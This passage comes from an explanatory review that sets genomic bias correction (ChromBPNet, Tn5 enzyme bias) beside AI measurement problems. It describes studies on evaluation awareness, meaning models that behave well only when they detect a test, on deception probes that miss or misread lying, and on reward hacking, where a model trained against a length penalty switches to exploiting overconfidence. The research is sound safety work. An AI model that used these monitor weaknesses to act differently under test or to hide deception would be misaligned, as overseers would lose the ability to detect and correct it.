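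ChromBPNet's bias-corrected predictions came much closer to the measured data. For AlphaGenome and BPNet, Cakmakci and Li trained an additional network to edit the predicted profiles so that they revealed less of the DNA sequence. This narrowed the gap with the measured data but made the profiles less accurate, especially at strong peaks.

### Multiple-choice layout as a sign of testing

Safety researchers want to know whether a language model can tell that someone is testing it, an ability they call evaluation awareness, because a model that can might behave well only during tests. A common way to look for this ability is to train a linear probe to separate a model's activations on benchmark questions from its activations on ordinary chat requests. But benchmark questions are often multiple-choice or short mathematical problems, and chat requests rarely are, so the probe could succeed by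 recognising the format.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by varying format and context separately. The benchmark questions came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which are standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The chat requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations. For tests in a casual format, Devbunova used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark of conversational reasoning. For deployment in a benchmark format, another language model rewrote suitable ShareGPT requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

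The standard probe was trained only on ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary chat requests. A "paired" probe was trained on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table shows how often each probe classified the prompts as evaluation.

| Probe | Benchmark questions (evaluation) | MuTual lines (evaluation) | Chat requests (deployment) | Chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions (deployment) |
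|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The design crosses format with context, so the effect of each can be calculated. For the standard probe, switching from casual to benchmark format raises the evaluation rate by 98.8 points for test prompts and 94.5 for deployment prompts, an average of about 97. Switching from deployment to test prompts raises it by 4.3 points in benchmark format and has no effect in casual format, an average of about 2. For the paired probe, format has an average effect of about 3 points and context has an average effect of about 96.

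Devbunova also ruled out length and tone as cues. Chat requests originally had a median length of 113 characters, against 248 for benchmark questions, so Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and drew the same number of chat requests for each bin. Rewriting chat requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout left the standard probe's evaluation rate at about zero, so the cue was layout, not tone. In an early version, some rewritten multiple-choice questions had the answer already filled in, and the standard probe classified only 55% to 70% of them as evaluation. The rate rose to 94% or 95% after Devbunova removed the answers, which shows that this artifact of the rewriting had hidden part of the effect.

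The paired probe's success is harder to interpret because its test prompts came from the same sources as its training prompts. Devbunova trained it on 80% of the prompts and tested it on the other 20%. All the deployment prompts, including the rewritten ones, derive from ShareGPT, and none of the evaluation prompts do. A probe that had only learned to recognise ShareGPT's subject matter would therefore produce much the same results in the table. The MuTual lines were also shorter than the other prompts, which gave the probe another cue.

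A probe classified 100% of the MuTual lines as evaluation, although each is the opening line of an everyday dialogue, without the benchmark's question, and contains little to suggest a test. The probe more likely detected the style of the dataset than a sense in the model that it was being tested. Devbunova describes these lines as only an approximation of a casual test. Both probes also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as deployment, although researchers wrote these prompts to test models. A stronger check would leave out whole sources, for example by training the probes without MuTual and then testing them on conversational tests from elsewhere.

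The standard probe's reliance on format might be faithful to the model, which may itself treat multiple-choice layout as the sign of a test. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of this in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. They gave Devbunova's prompts to open models and asked them to judge whether each prompt was an evaluation. The best AUROC in 32 runs was 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Devbunova probed, scored 0.644 on ordinary transcripts but 0.491 on the crossed prompts, no better than guessing. Like several other models, it mostly relied on format.

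Nayan and colleagues also found that probes kept an AUROC above 0.98 under rewrites that pushed the models' own judgements below chance. They interpret this as evidence that the internal representation remains intact even when the behaviour fails. But a rewrite that preserves meaning also preserves each source's subject matter, so the probes could have been recognising that instead. The models' own judgements also matter for safety, because a distinction that a probe can read but the model doesn't use won't make the model behave differently under test.

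### How the choice of prompt sets the probe's direction

The wording used to announce an evaluation can determine what a probe finds, even when the tasks are identical. Many studies build their probe without fitting a classifier. They average the model's activations on prompts that announce an evaluation, subtract the average on prompts that suggest ordinary use, and score new examples along the resulting direction. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways to announce an evaluation and six ways to suggest ordinary use, and put the same task text inside each. Pairing each evaluation wording with each ordinary-use wording gave 36 directions for every model.

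Two directions built from the same pair of wordings but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions built from different pairs of wordings had an average similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. The directions therefore depended heavily on the wording and hardly at all on the task text.

Researchers had used such scores to ask whether larger models are more aware of evaluation, and two published studies had reached different answers. Noël could reproduce either answer by choosing the wording. Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between score and model size was positive for 21 pairs of wordings and negative for 15, ranging from −0.988 to +0.939. Correlations over four models can easily be extreme by chance, but the slopes for each pair were largely consistent when Noël recalculated them on separate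 halves of the test items. Noël also found both positive and negative correlations in two other model families.

Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. A much larger share arose because the models' ranking changed with the wording, and adding test items can't average this out. Noël estimates that the reliability of a comparison between models, on a scale from 0 to 1, would rise to only 0.021 with unlimited test items and a single wording, but to 0.541 with unlimited wordings.

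The test set had a format shortcut as well. Its 400 items came from a widely used dataset in which the evaluation examples are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment examples are real user requests. A classifier using only word counts separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" predicted evaluation, while "write" and "me" predicted deployment. A high probe score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model represents being tested. It isn't evidence against such a representation either, and Noël makes no claim about whether models have one. One of the two published scaling results also held after correcting for the choice of each model's best layer. Its correlation fell only from 0.600 to 0.561, though Noël did not test how it would change with other wordings.

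### Lies, sarcasm and rehearsed lines

Easy cues for a deception probe include false statements, role-play and stories about people who lie. Gupta and colleagues tested two existing probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on responses that contain these cues but aren't meant to deceive anyone. One probe was built from pairs of instructions to be honest or deceptive, the other from role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie.

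In one test, the model plays an actor rehearsing a scene as a student with late homework, and recites the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." Other tests ask for sarcastic answers, or for a game in which only wrong answers are allowed. Both probes falsely flagged 87% to 100% of the responses on these tests. When the model instead translated or paraphrased a character's lie, the false alarm rate stayed below 36%. On a test with a medieval peasant who sincerely holds false beliefs, the role-play probe flagged 96% of the responses and the instruction-based probe flagged 4%.

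Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes detect role-play, false content or deception as a topic, rather than an intention to deceive. The high rates on sarcasm and recital support this, but the low rates on other tests are less reassuring than they look. In the published paraphrase example, the model surrounds the lie with neutral commentary, and averaging the probe's output over the whole response would dilute any signal from the lie. In the published example from another low-scoring test, the model plays an alien new to Earth and its answer is true. The tests show that the probes respond to harmless text, but they don't fully separate the features that could cause the response.

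The training labels help to explain the confusion. A probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions has the label "the instruction was deceptive", while its users care about whether the model lied. Jayabahu works out how often the two labels agree when both instructions are equally common:

agreement = ½ × [(1 − lie rate under honest instructions) + lie rate under deceptive instructions].

If a model lies 2% of the time under honest instructions and 96% of the time under deceptive ones, the labels for lying and for deceptive instructions agree in 97% of cases. The training data therefore give very little evidence of which one a probe has learned. Jayabahu built probes of this kind and tested them only on responses to deceptive instructions, where the model sometimes lied and sometimes didn't. Only two of the five test splits had enough examples of both, and the AUROCs on those were 0.607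 and 0.080, so the probes did not consistently track lying.

### Cues that never come apart

At 100% agreement, the training data say nothing at all about which label the probe has learned. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing, and the game in which a model tells the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival is an example. Let t be the true answer and p the answer the rules prescribe, each coded as +1 or −1, and suppose a probe computes

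score = u·t + v·p.

With an ally, p always equals t, so the score is (u + v)·t and depends on the weights only through their sum. With a rival, p always equals −t, so the score is (u − v)·t. The table shows three probes that are identical with an ally.

| Weight on truth (u) | Weight on prescribed answer (v) | Score with an ally | Score with a rival | AUROC for truth with a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
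| 2 | 0 | 2t | 2t | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2t | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 2t | −2t | 0 |

All three probes give the same score on every conversation with an ally, so more of these conversations can't distinguish them, and neither can cross-validation or a significance test. The fitting procedure may still select one. A penalty on large weights, for instance, would select the probe in the middle row, but that choice would come from the penalty, not the data. Inspecting the weights also can't show which activations carry the truth and which carry the prescribed answer. To find that out, a researcher would need examples where the two differ.

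In Jayabahu's experiments, two such probes perfectly classified unseen ally conversations for one version of a prompt to Llama-3.1-8B. One was trained on conversations with that prompt, the other on conversations with a different prompt. On the same set of rival conversations, however, their AUROCs for truth were 0.080 and 0.986. Aliasing doesn't always make a probe rank examples backwards. In two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the truth, ally-trained probes still scored 0.815 and 0.969.

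Most shortcuts are less extreme, and the data then contain some examples that separate the cues. For a linear regression with two cues whose correlation is r, n examples separate their effects about as precisely as

n × (1 − r²)

examples with uncorrelated cues would. In the invented DNA set at the start, the correlation between GC content and the motif is 0.9, so its 2,000 sequences are worth about 380. At a correlation of 0.99 they would be worth about 40, and at exactly 1 they would be worth nothing.

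Researchers can find out which cue a trained model uses by constructing inputs in which the cues differ and checking its output, but to learn which cue the cell uses, they have to measure real DNA in which the cues differ.

### Matching or crossing

Matching and crossing both supply examples in which the cues don't occur together. Matching selects them from existing data, which suits DNA because the genome is large enough to contain many GC-rich stretches that a given factor doesn't bind. The examples stay natural, but matching only controls for the properties the researcher lists. Devbunova's length matching worked as intended, for example, but the standard probe still relied almost entirely on format.

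Crossing includes every combination of cue and label, so researchers can use it to measure how strongly a model or probe relies on each cue and to stop a newly trained one from learning the shortcut. Some combinations rarely occur naturally, so researchers have to make them, which can leave traces such as the filled-in answers in Devbunova's rewritten prompts. Each additional two-valued cue also doubles the number of combinations. One cue and a two-valued label give four groups, as in Devbunova's design, but five cues and the label give 64.

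Researchers who control the task can instead randomise a cue. In Jayabahu's main experiments, the letters for the two possible answers changed on every trial, so a probe couldn't succeed by learning which letter the model was about to write. Prompt wording would be harder to randomise because nobody can list every way to announce an evaluation, but researchers can use several wordings. Noël estimates that about nine would make comparisons between models acceptably reliable if the models differ as much as published results suggest. With the smaller differences Noël measured among the Qwen2.5 models, no number of wordings would be enough on its own.

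Deception monitoring has a further difficulty because Jayabahu's remedy for aliasing, training on conversations with both allies and rivals, requires examples labelled as deceptive. Developers may have none for a model that they haven't yet caught deceiving anyone. They can still use sarcasm, fiction and rehearsed lines to measure how often a probe raises false alarms, but these harmless examples don't show how much real deception it would miss.

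## Measurement bias and how to factor it out

Matching and crossing change which examples a model sees, so they can't remove a distortion that measurement adds to every example. The enzyme preferences in ATAC-seq and DNase-seq data are one such distortion, and a model that predicts the data accurately will learn them along with the biology. Genomics researchers correct for this with bias factorization, in which they model the distortion separately, freeze that model, and train a second one on whatever the first leaves unexplained. AI researchers have tried similar corrections on the systems that score language-model outputs, with mixed results.

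### Motifs that belong to the enzyme

Two copies of Tn5, the enzyme used in ATAC-seq, work together to insert two tags into the DNA nine bases apart. How readily they do so depends on the surrounding sequence. DNase I, which cuts the DNA directly, distorts the data less.

Pampari and colleagues found this bias in the explanations of their first, uncorrected model. They used DeepLIFT to score the letters of 30,000 ATAC-seq peaks, separately for the total count of fragment ends and for the profile, which is how those ends are distributed across positions. They then ran TF-MoDISco on the scores. The total-count scores produced motifs of familiar transcription factors such as CTCF and SP1. The profile scores produced several motifs that matched no known factor and strongly resembled the sequence preference of Tn5, along with some real motifs that were rarer and distorted. The DNase-seq model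 yielded only one enzyme motif, and its influence was weaker.

DeepLIFT correctly attributed the model's predictions to the enzyme motifs. When Pampari and colleagues put the sequences Tn5 prefers into random DNA, the uncorrected model's predicted profile changed. The model was also right about the experiment, since Tn5 inserts more tags at these sequences. The bias came from the measurement, and testing on held-out chromosomes can't reveal it because Tn5 has the same preferences on every chromosome.

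Recognising an enzyme motif can depend on small choices in data processing. Analysts usually shift ATAC-seq reads by four letters on one DNA strand and five on the other, to locate the centre of the Tn5 pair. Pampari and colleagues found that this leaves the strands misaligned by one letter, and that a model trained on such data learned a blurred motif that no longer looked like Tn5's. Shifting both strands by four letters fixed the problem. An analyst who used the conventional shift and searched the results for Tn5's known motif might have concluded that the model had not learned the enzyme's bias.

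### How ChromBPNet separates the enzyme from the cell

To model the enzyme Tn5 alone, Pampari and colleagues needed data on where it inserts tags without the influence of transcription factors. They used closed chromatin, the tightly packed DNA outside the peaks, where Tn5 still inserts an occasional tag and its preferences largely determine the position. They chose background regions with the same GC content as the peaks and discarded those with too many fragment ends. The initial cutoff was 80% of the count that 99% of peaks exceed. They then trained a small network on the remaining regions, giving it only the 81 letters around each position as input.

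Some of these regions might still be slightly open, and the network would then learn transcription factor motifs and later remove them as if they were bias. To check, Pampari and colleagues ran DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco on the bias model. If a transcription factor motif appeared, they lowered the cutoff and trained again. The finished Tn5 models predicted the shape of the profile in peaks fairly well, but their predicted total counts had a correlation of −0.16 with the measured values. A model that has learned the enzyme's preferences but not which DNA is open should behave this way.

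They then froze the bias model, rescaled its output to suit the higher counts in peaks, and attached a larger network that sees 1,041 letters. Cakmakci and Li describe how the two outputs combine. For the profile, the model adds the two sets of logits before the softmax, the function that exponentiates each logit and divides by the total to give probabilities:

profile = softmax(z_bias + z_residual).

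For the counts, each network predicts the logarithm of a total, and the model joins them by log-sum-exp:

log N = log(exp(n_bias) + exp(n_residual)).

The two models' counts therefore add, so 50 fragment ends from the bias model and 950 from the larger model make 1,000. The profiles multiply, so a sequence that Tn5 favours sevenfold gets seven times as many ends wherever it occurs. After training, the researchers disconnect the bias model and keep only the larger model's predictions.

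A small example has three positions. Tn5 strongly favours position 1, and a bound protein partly shields position 3.

| Position | Bias logit | Residual logit | Sum | Combined probability | Residual alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

In the combined profile, position 1 dominates and the protection at position 3 is hard to notice. Without the bias logits, positions 1 and 2 are equal and the protection is easy to see.

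The frozen bias model also changes what the larger network learns. As with yes-or-no labels, the push on each logit is the measured share minus the predicted share. Suppose the combined column gives the measured shares. A network trained alone would start by predicting one third at every position, so the push at position 1 would be 0.84 − 0.33 = 0.51, the largest of the three. With the bias model attached, the starting predictions are already 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The push at position 1 drops to about 0.06, no stronger than the downward push at position 3, so training does little to make the larger network learn the enzyme's preferences.

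Freezing is essential because peak data can't determine how to split the prediction between the bias and residual networks. Adding 1 to the bias logit at some position and subtracting 1 from the residual logit leaves every combined prediction unchanged. If both networks could train freely on peaks, either one could learn the enzyme's preferences. For the same reason, good predictions from the combined model are no evidence that the correction worked. In K562, a leukaemia cell line, the combined model predicted the measured data about as well as the model without a bias component.

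### Checking the split

Pampari and colleagues therefore tested the correction in other ways. When they repeated the motif analysis on the corrected profiles, the enzyme motifs were gone for both assays. The remaining motifs belonged to known transcription factors and agreed with the motifs from the total counts, which enzyme bias had never affected.

A negative control used the transcription factor GATA1. A bound protein shields the DNA beneath it, which leaves a dip in the profile called a footprint. The cell line GM12878 does not produce GATA factors, so a footprint at a GATA1 motif in these cells must be false. The uncorrected model predicted one identical to the footprint from the bias model alone. The footprint disappeared after correction. This evidence is convincing because the right answer was known from the cells' biology, independently of any model.

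The broadest check compared ATAC-seq and DNase-seq, which use different enzymes to measure open DNA. Because both measure the same thing, their profiles should agree once the enzyme effects are removed. The researchers measured disagreement by the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles with no overlap.

| Profiles compared in K562 | Average distance between ATAC-seq and DNase-seq |
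|---|---|
| Measured | 0.81 |
| Predicted, uncorrected | 0.58 |
| Predicted, corrected | 0.26 |

The drop from 0.81 to 0.58 comes from using predicted profiles, which smooth out the noise in the sparse measured ones. Only the drop from 0.58 to 0.26 shows the effect of removing the enzymes' bias. A correction that flattened both profiles would also make them agree, but the corrected profiles kept their structure. Footprint depth still differed from factor to factor, and the depths from the two assays had a correlation of 0.98. DNase-seq footprints also stayed narrower, at 25 to 35 letters against 35 to 40 for the other assay, as expected from a smaller enzyme.

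Biologists now use the method on a large scale. Liu, Jessa and colleagues (2026), in *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development*, trained ChromBPNet models for 203 types of fetal cell and kept those for 189. But the correction can fail. *Epigenomic landscape of single vascular cells reflects developmental origin and disease risk* reused a bias model from one type of aortic cell for other blood-vessel cells, and its researchers retrained any model that still responded to Tn5's favoured sequence with the bias part disconnected. Retraining until a model passes is sensible, but it makes passing weaker evidence that the bias is gone, since some models may pass by luck. *FOSL2 regulates endothelial cell state and chromatin accessibility in systemic sclerosis* reports that motifs resembling Tn5's appeared in the bias model but not in the corrected model.

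### Why naked DNA gave a worse bias model

Pampari and colleagues found that correction for Tn5 bias got worse when they trained the bias model on naked DNA instead of closed chromatin. Closed chromatin is an imperfect place to observe the enzyme because a few transcription factors may still bind there, while naked DNA has been stripped of all proteins in a laboratory. But the naked-DNA model had learned a stronger preference for A and T at certain positions. After correction, the profile attributions in GM12878 showed a strong spurious preference for G and C, and some of the Tn5 bias remained.

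This can happen because the formula for the profile makes the larger network correct the bias model's errors. If Tn5 favours A and T more strongly on naked DNA than in chromatin, the bias logits for A and T are too high. The larger network learns to lower them, and once the bias model is removed, this correction looks like a preference for G and C. Tn5 evidently behaves differently on naked DNA than in the cell. By contrast, a bias model from the closed chromatin of HepG2, a liver cell line, worked well on GM12878. A little contamination with real signal, which the researchers could look for and remove, did less harm than measuring the enzyme under the wrong conditions.

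### The same equation in language processing

Language researchers had developed nearly the same method in 2019 to deal with shortcuts in text datasets. In one standard task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or neither. In the training data, negation words are a sign of contradiction, so a model can do well without understanding either sentence. In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) first trained a model on such cues alone, then fitted a second model to the residual so that it concentrated on examples the cues couldn't predict.

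Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, used a product of experts, which multiplies the probabilities from two models. If b holds the bias-only model's probabilities for the possible answers and p holds the main model's, then

combined = softmax(log p + log b).

This is ChromBPNet's profile formula with answers in place of DNA positions. Clark and colleagues also froze the bias-only model during training and dropped it for testing. Their best variants raised accuracy by 12 points on image questions whose usual answers had changed, and by 9 points on a reading test with distracting sentences.

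The product is justified if, among examples with the same correct answer, the shortcut is independent of everything else in the input. Clark and colleagues built a dataset that violates this assumption. They started each example with a token that usually indicated the correct answer and ended it with a token that showed whether the first was reliable. The frozen bias-only model saw only the first token. When that token was random, the main model assigned a probability of 22.5% to the answer it indicated, while an unbiased model would have assigned 33%. The main model had learned to cancel the frozen model's contribution on these examples, and it continued to do so after the frozen model was removed, much as the spurious G and C preference remained with naked DNA.

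They fixed this by multiplying log b by a learned weight that depends on the input, which brought the figure to 34.5%. But because the weight is learned, training sometimes set it to zero and let the main model learn the shortcut.

The two methods are mathematically similar, but their bias models are trained on different data. Clark and colleagues used the same labelled examples as for the main model, while Pampari and colleagues deliberately chose regions without the signal they wanted to keep.

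### How a correction removes real quality

Many recent corrections target reward models, which are networks that learn from human comparisons to score responses. Developers use these scores to train language models by reinforcement learning. Reward models often give longer responses higher scores whether or not they are better. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, used a product of experts to reduce this bias. They trained a large network together with a much smaller one, gave the smaller one noisy input and a higher learning rate so that it would learn crude cues such as length, and discarded it before reinforcement learning. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes training a separate model to fit the effect of length, and training the reward model so that its scores are uncorrelated with the separate model's output.

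Both methods estimate the bias from responses that also differ in quality. If longer responses really are better on average, part of the apparent length effect is quality, and the correction removes it. Suppose a score is

s = q + 1.2a,

where q is the true quality, a is length, both have a variance of 1, and their correlation is ρ. The best linear prediction of the score from length is (1.2 + ρ)a, because length also predicts quality. Subtracting it leaves q − ρa, whose correlation with quality is √(1 − ρ²). If the researcher instead estimates the length effect from responses of equal quality, the estimate is 1.2a, and subtracting that leaves exactly q. The table gives the correlation of each score with true quality.

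| Correlation between length and quality | Uncorrected score | Bias fitted on ordinary responses | Bias fitted at equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

When the correlation between bias and signal exceeds about 0.53, the ordinary correction does more harm than good. The correlation is harmful only when the researcher has to estimate the bias from data in which both vary. Estimating the bias from closed chromatin largely avoids this problem.

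Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, simulated the same kind of score with random noise added. With no correlation, subtracting the predictable part raised the AUROC for quality from 0.783 to 0.951. At a correlation of 0.8, the subtraction lowered the AUROC from 0.933 to 0.737. They then showed the damage on real code, with three language models judging whether programs were correct. The judges had no detectable overall bias towards commented code. But when Weon and Kang selected programs so that the correct ones were always commented, the correction still subtracted a format effect, and the judges' success at picking the correct program fell by 0.27 to 0.33.

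The usual diagnostics don't reliably catch this. In the simulation, a score could pass every check that Weon and Kang made before the correction and still be worse after it. Testing on only some of the examples can also mislead. On a set of reading questions, the correction raised AUROC from 0.706 to 0.882 for the examples that surface cues predicted wrongly, but lowered it from 0.932 to 0.836 over all examples. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports the same trade-off for two earlier length corrections, which improved accuracy where the better response was shorter and often reduced it where the better response was longer.

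### Where the bias can be seen alone

An automated judge, a language model that grades or compares responses, plays much the same part as Tn5. Every score passes through it, and its preferences leave a mark on all of them. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that ordinary comparisons can't separate these preferences from quality. In their model, the log-odds that a judge prefers response A to response B are

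θ_A − θ_B + c(x_A − x_B) + κ,

where θ is quality, x is 1 for an elaborate response and 0 for a terse one, c is the judge's bias towards elaboration, and κ is its preference for whichever response comes first. Adding any amount δ to the quality of every elaborate response and subtracting δ from c leaves all the predictions unchanged. ChromBPNet's logits have the same freedom. More comparisons don't help: in 48 sets of real judgements, every value of c fitted equally well, even with 26 times as much data.

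Statistical software will still return a value for c, but that value comes from the prior assumption that elaboration and quality are unrelated. When the data were constructed to make this assumption true, the correction helped five cheap, biased judges recover 20 to 32 percentage points more of the truly best answers. It did nothing for the strongest judges, which had little bias to remove. As elaboration and quality became more correlated, the correction helped less, and it began to do harm at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setup.

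Xu and colleagues supply the missing information by showing the judge the same content in a terse and an elaborate version. Both versions have the same θ, so any difference in the verdicts must come from the bias. When researchers can't control the wording, Xu and colleagues suggest testing the correction on a small set of items with trusted labels. With at least ten such items, no harmful correction passed their test in 6,000 simulated decisions.

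Weon and Kang used paired versions to examine a reward model that scores code. They took 353 programming problems, each with a correct and a faulty solution, and made a commented copy of every solution. Comments don't affect whether a program works, so the design separates format from correctness. The reward model scored a plain correct solution above a commented faulty one only 50.7% of the time. After the correction it did so 58.6% of the time, and its ability to tell correct from faulty code in the same format hardly changed. Correcting for the wrong cue can amplify the bias. Correcting for length alone did so here, because the model gave higher scores for explanatory text at the start of a program but lower scores for a bare comment line.

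Paired texts can also locate a bias inside the network. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, compared a reward model's activations on wordy and concise versions of correct answers to the same mathematics questions. The average difference gives a direction p, scaled to length 1, and they removed it from each activation h:

h_new = h − (p·h)p.

This reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and answer position, without a significant loss of accuracy on a general benchmark. It didn't work well for sycophancy, the tendency to favour agreement with the user, or for a preference for the writing style of particular models. Fein and colleagues suggest that no single direction captures these.

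Removing a direction is also cruder than ChromBPNet's subtraction. The researcher uses pairs that isolate the bias to find p, but the formula then deletes everything along p, including any information about quality. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that directly suppressing activations harms reward models for a similar reason. It uses paired responses to find sparse-autoencoder features that respond to style, and suppresses only those. Accuracy on the hard part of a benchmark, where style and quality conflict, rose by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models.

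Sometimes a researcher can remove the signal and measure the bias alone. In *RLPR*, a 2025 paper on training models to reason, the reward for a piece of reasoning is based on the probability the model then assigns to a reference answer. Some answers are easy to guess, so the method also measures the answer's probability without reasoning and subtracts it. If the probability is 0.6 without reasoning and 0.7 with it, the reward is 0.1. Closed chromatin provides a similar baseline, although the subtraction in *RLPR* assumes that the effects of guessability and reasoning on the probability add up.

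The same approach could help with the automated labelling of sparse-autoencoder features, where a language model reads the texts that activate a feature and proposes a description. A researcher could give the labeller random groups of texts, which share no theme except by chance. Any description it often produces for these groups reflects the labeller's bias and deserves less trust when it appears for a real feature.

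Prompt templates are harder to deal with. For a probe of evaluation awareness, a researcher could first fit a score to layout alone, freeze it, and train the probe on the rest:

probability of "evaluation" = σ(layout score + w·h + c),

where σ turns a logit into a probability. To estimate the layout score properly, the researcher would need prompts that vary in layout but not in whether they are tests, such as Devbunova's rewritten chat requests. On ordinary benchmark and chat prompts, layout predicts the label almost perfectly, so the frozen score would account for nearly everything and leave the probe little to learn from. The wording that announces a test is worse still. It is part of the template and also the very thing that tells the model about the test, so there is no prompt in which one is present without the other.

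### Corrections that stop fitting

Even a well-measured bias can change between the data used to measure it and the data that need correcting, as Tn5's did between naked DNA and chromatin. Weon and Kang applied their correction for comments to three other styles of edit. The correction reduced the bias for one, overshot for another and increased the bias for the third. *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds that the bias towards long answers differs between families of language models, so a correction fitted to one provider's judge may not suit another's. Corrections also go out of date. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, whose developers had curated the training data to discourage wordiness, now penalise correct answers for being long.

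Comparing two language-model judges is a weaker check for bias than comparing ATAC-seq with DNase-seq. The enzymes in those assays, Tn5 and DNase I, have different sequence preferences, so a distortion from one is unlikely to appear in the other. Many such judges are biased toward elaborate answers, so agreement between two of them doesn't show that the bias has been removed.

Reinforcement learning creates a further problem, because the language model adapts to the corrected reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty on long responses. The responses became shorter as intended, but they also expressed too much confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. The language model had switched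 from exploiting length to exploiting another cue that the reward model scored highly.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish this outcome from a successful correction, even if the researcher knows the true quality of every response. The harm appears only in responses the newly trained model writes, so they recommend evaluating those and tracking other features, such as confidence and sycophancy, alongside the one being corrected. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved. ChromBPNet doesn't have this problem as long as biologists only read its corrected profiles, because the DNA they study doesn't change in response to the model.

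## Attribution methods that disagree or explain untrained networks

Correcting a genomic model for enzyme bias makes it reflect the cell more accurately, but an attribution method can still misdescribe the corrected model. Some of these errors result from how the method calculates attributions. Researchers have found others by running several methods on the same model, or one method on an untrained network.

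### A part of the gradient that DNA never constrains

In one-hot DNA, the four numbers at each position always add up to 1. This is true of all the training and test sequences, so they don't constrain the network's output for inputs with any other sum. But a gradient describes how the output changes when one of the four numbers rises and the other three stay the same, which makes the sum greater than 1.

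To see the consequence, take any trained model and add

c × (x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T − 1)

to its output, for one position and some constant c. The bracket is zero for every real sequence, so no prediction changes, but all four gradients at that position rise by c. Suppose the letter present is A, and the gradients for A, C, G and T were 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Gradient times input gives the A a score of 0.9. With c = −0.7 the gradients become 0.2, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.2, and the score falls to 0.2, although nobody could tell the two models apart by testing them on DNA.

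Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove this arbitrary part by subtracting the average of the four gradients from each of them. The average is 0.6 in the original model and −0.1 in the altered one, and after subtraction both give 0.3, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. In geometric terms, the inputs that add up to 1 lie on a flat surface called a simplex, and the vector n = ½(1, 1, 1, 1) points straight out of it. The correction keeps only the part of the gradient G that runs along the surface:

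G_corrected = G − (G·n)n.

For DNA, (G·n)n is the average gradient repeated four times. Biologists follow the same convention when they require the weights at each position of a position weight matrix to average zero.

The gradient in the example points about 74 degrees away from the surface. In the networks that Majdandzic and colleagues examined, the angle was above 60 degrees at 5% to 15% of the positions in each map and above 30 degrees at 20% to 40%. They also trained networks on artificial sequences with known motifs, 50 times for each design. The correction consistently brought the maps closer to the truth for all four gradient methods. Larger random starting weights made the problem worse, as one would expect if the unwanted component is left over from before training.

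The correction takes one line of code. It makes little visible difference at many of the positions with large angles, because their scores are low. In silico mutagenesis doesn't need the correction, because it runs the model only on real sequences. A gradient estimate of the effect of swapping one letter for another doesn't need it either. For example, the estimated effect of changing A to C is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 before the correction and −0.1 − 0.3 = −0.4 after it. The same correction should work for a language model's tokens, which are also categories, but not for the activations inside a network, which don't follow the sum rule.

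### Rough functions with accurate predictions

Subtracting the average doesn't help if the function is jagged along the simplex itself. Nagai and colleagues attribute such roughness to noise and to overfitting that does no harm to accuracy. A one-dimensional example shows how large its effect on gradients can be. Suppose the right answer is f(x) = x, and the network has instead learned

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x).

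If the correct output is x, a network that computes x + 0.01 sin(1000x) is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its gradient is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11. Two equally accurate networks with slightly different sine terms could therefore assign gradient scores of opposite sign to the same letter. In silico mutagenesis instead moves x all the way from 0 to 1, which changes the output by 1.008, very close to the correct 1.

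Averaging is the usual remedy. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise added; Majdandzic and colleagues used 25 copies. Researchers can also average the maps from several networks trained from different random starts. This cancels errors that differ between the networks but keeps any error they share, such as reliance on base composition.

### Five methods on the same predictions

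In their audit of transcription factor binding, Zhou and colleagues compared the scores from five attribution methods on the same trained models. They ranked the letters of each test sequence by absolute score and calculated the rank correlation for every pair of methods. In silico mutagenesis and LIME had the highest average correlation, 0.373, while integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian averaged −0.021.

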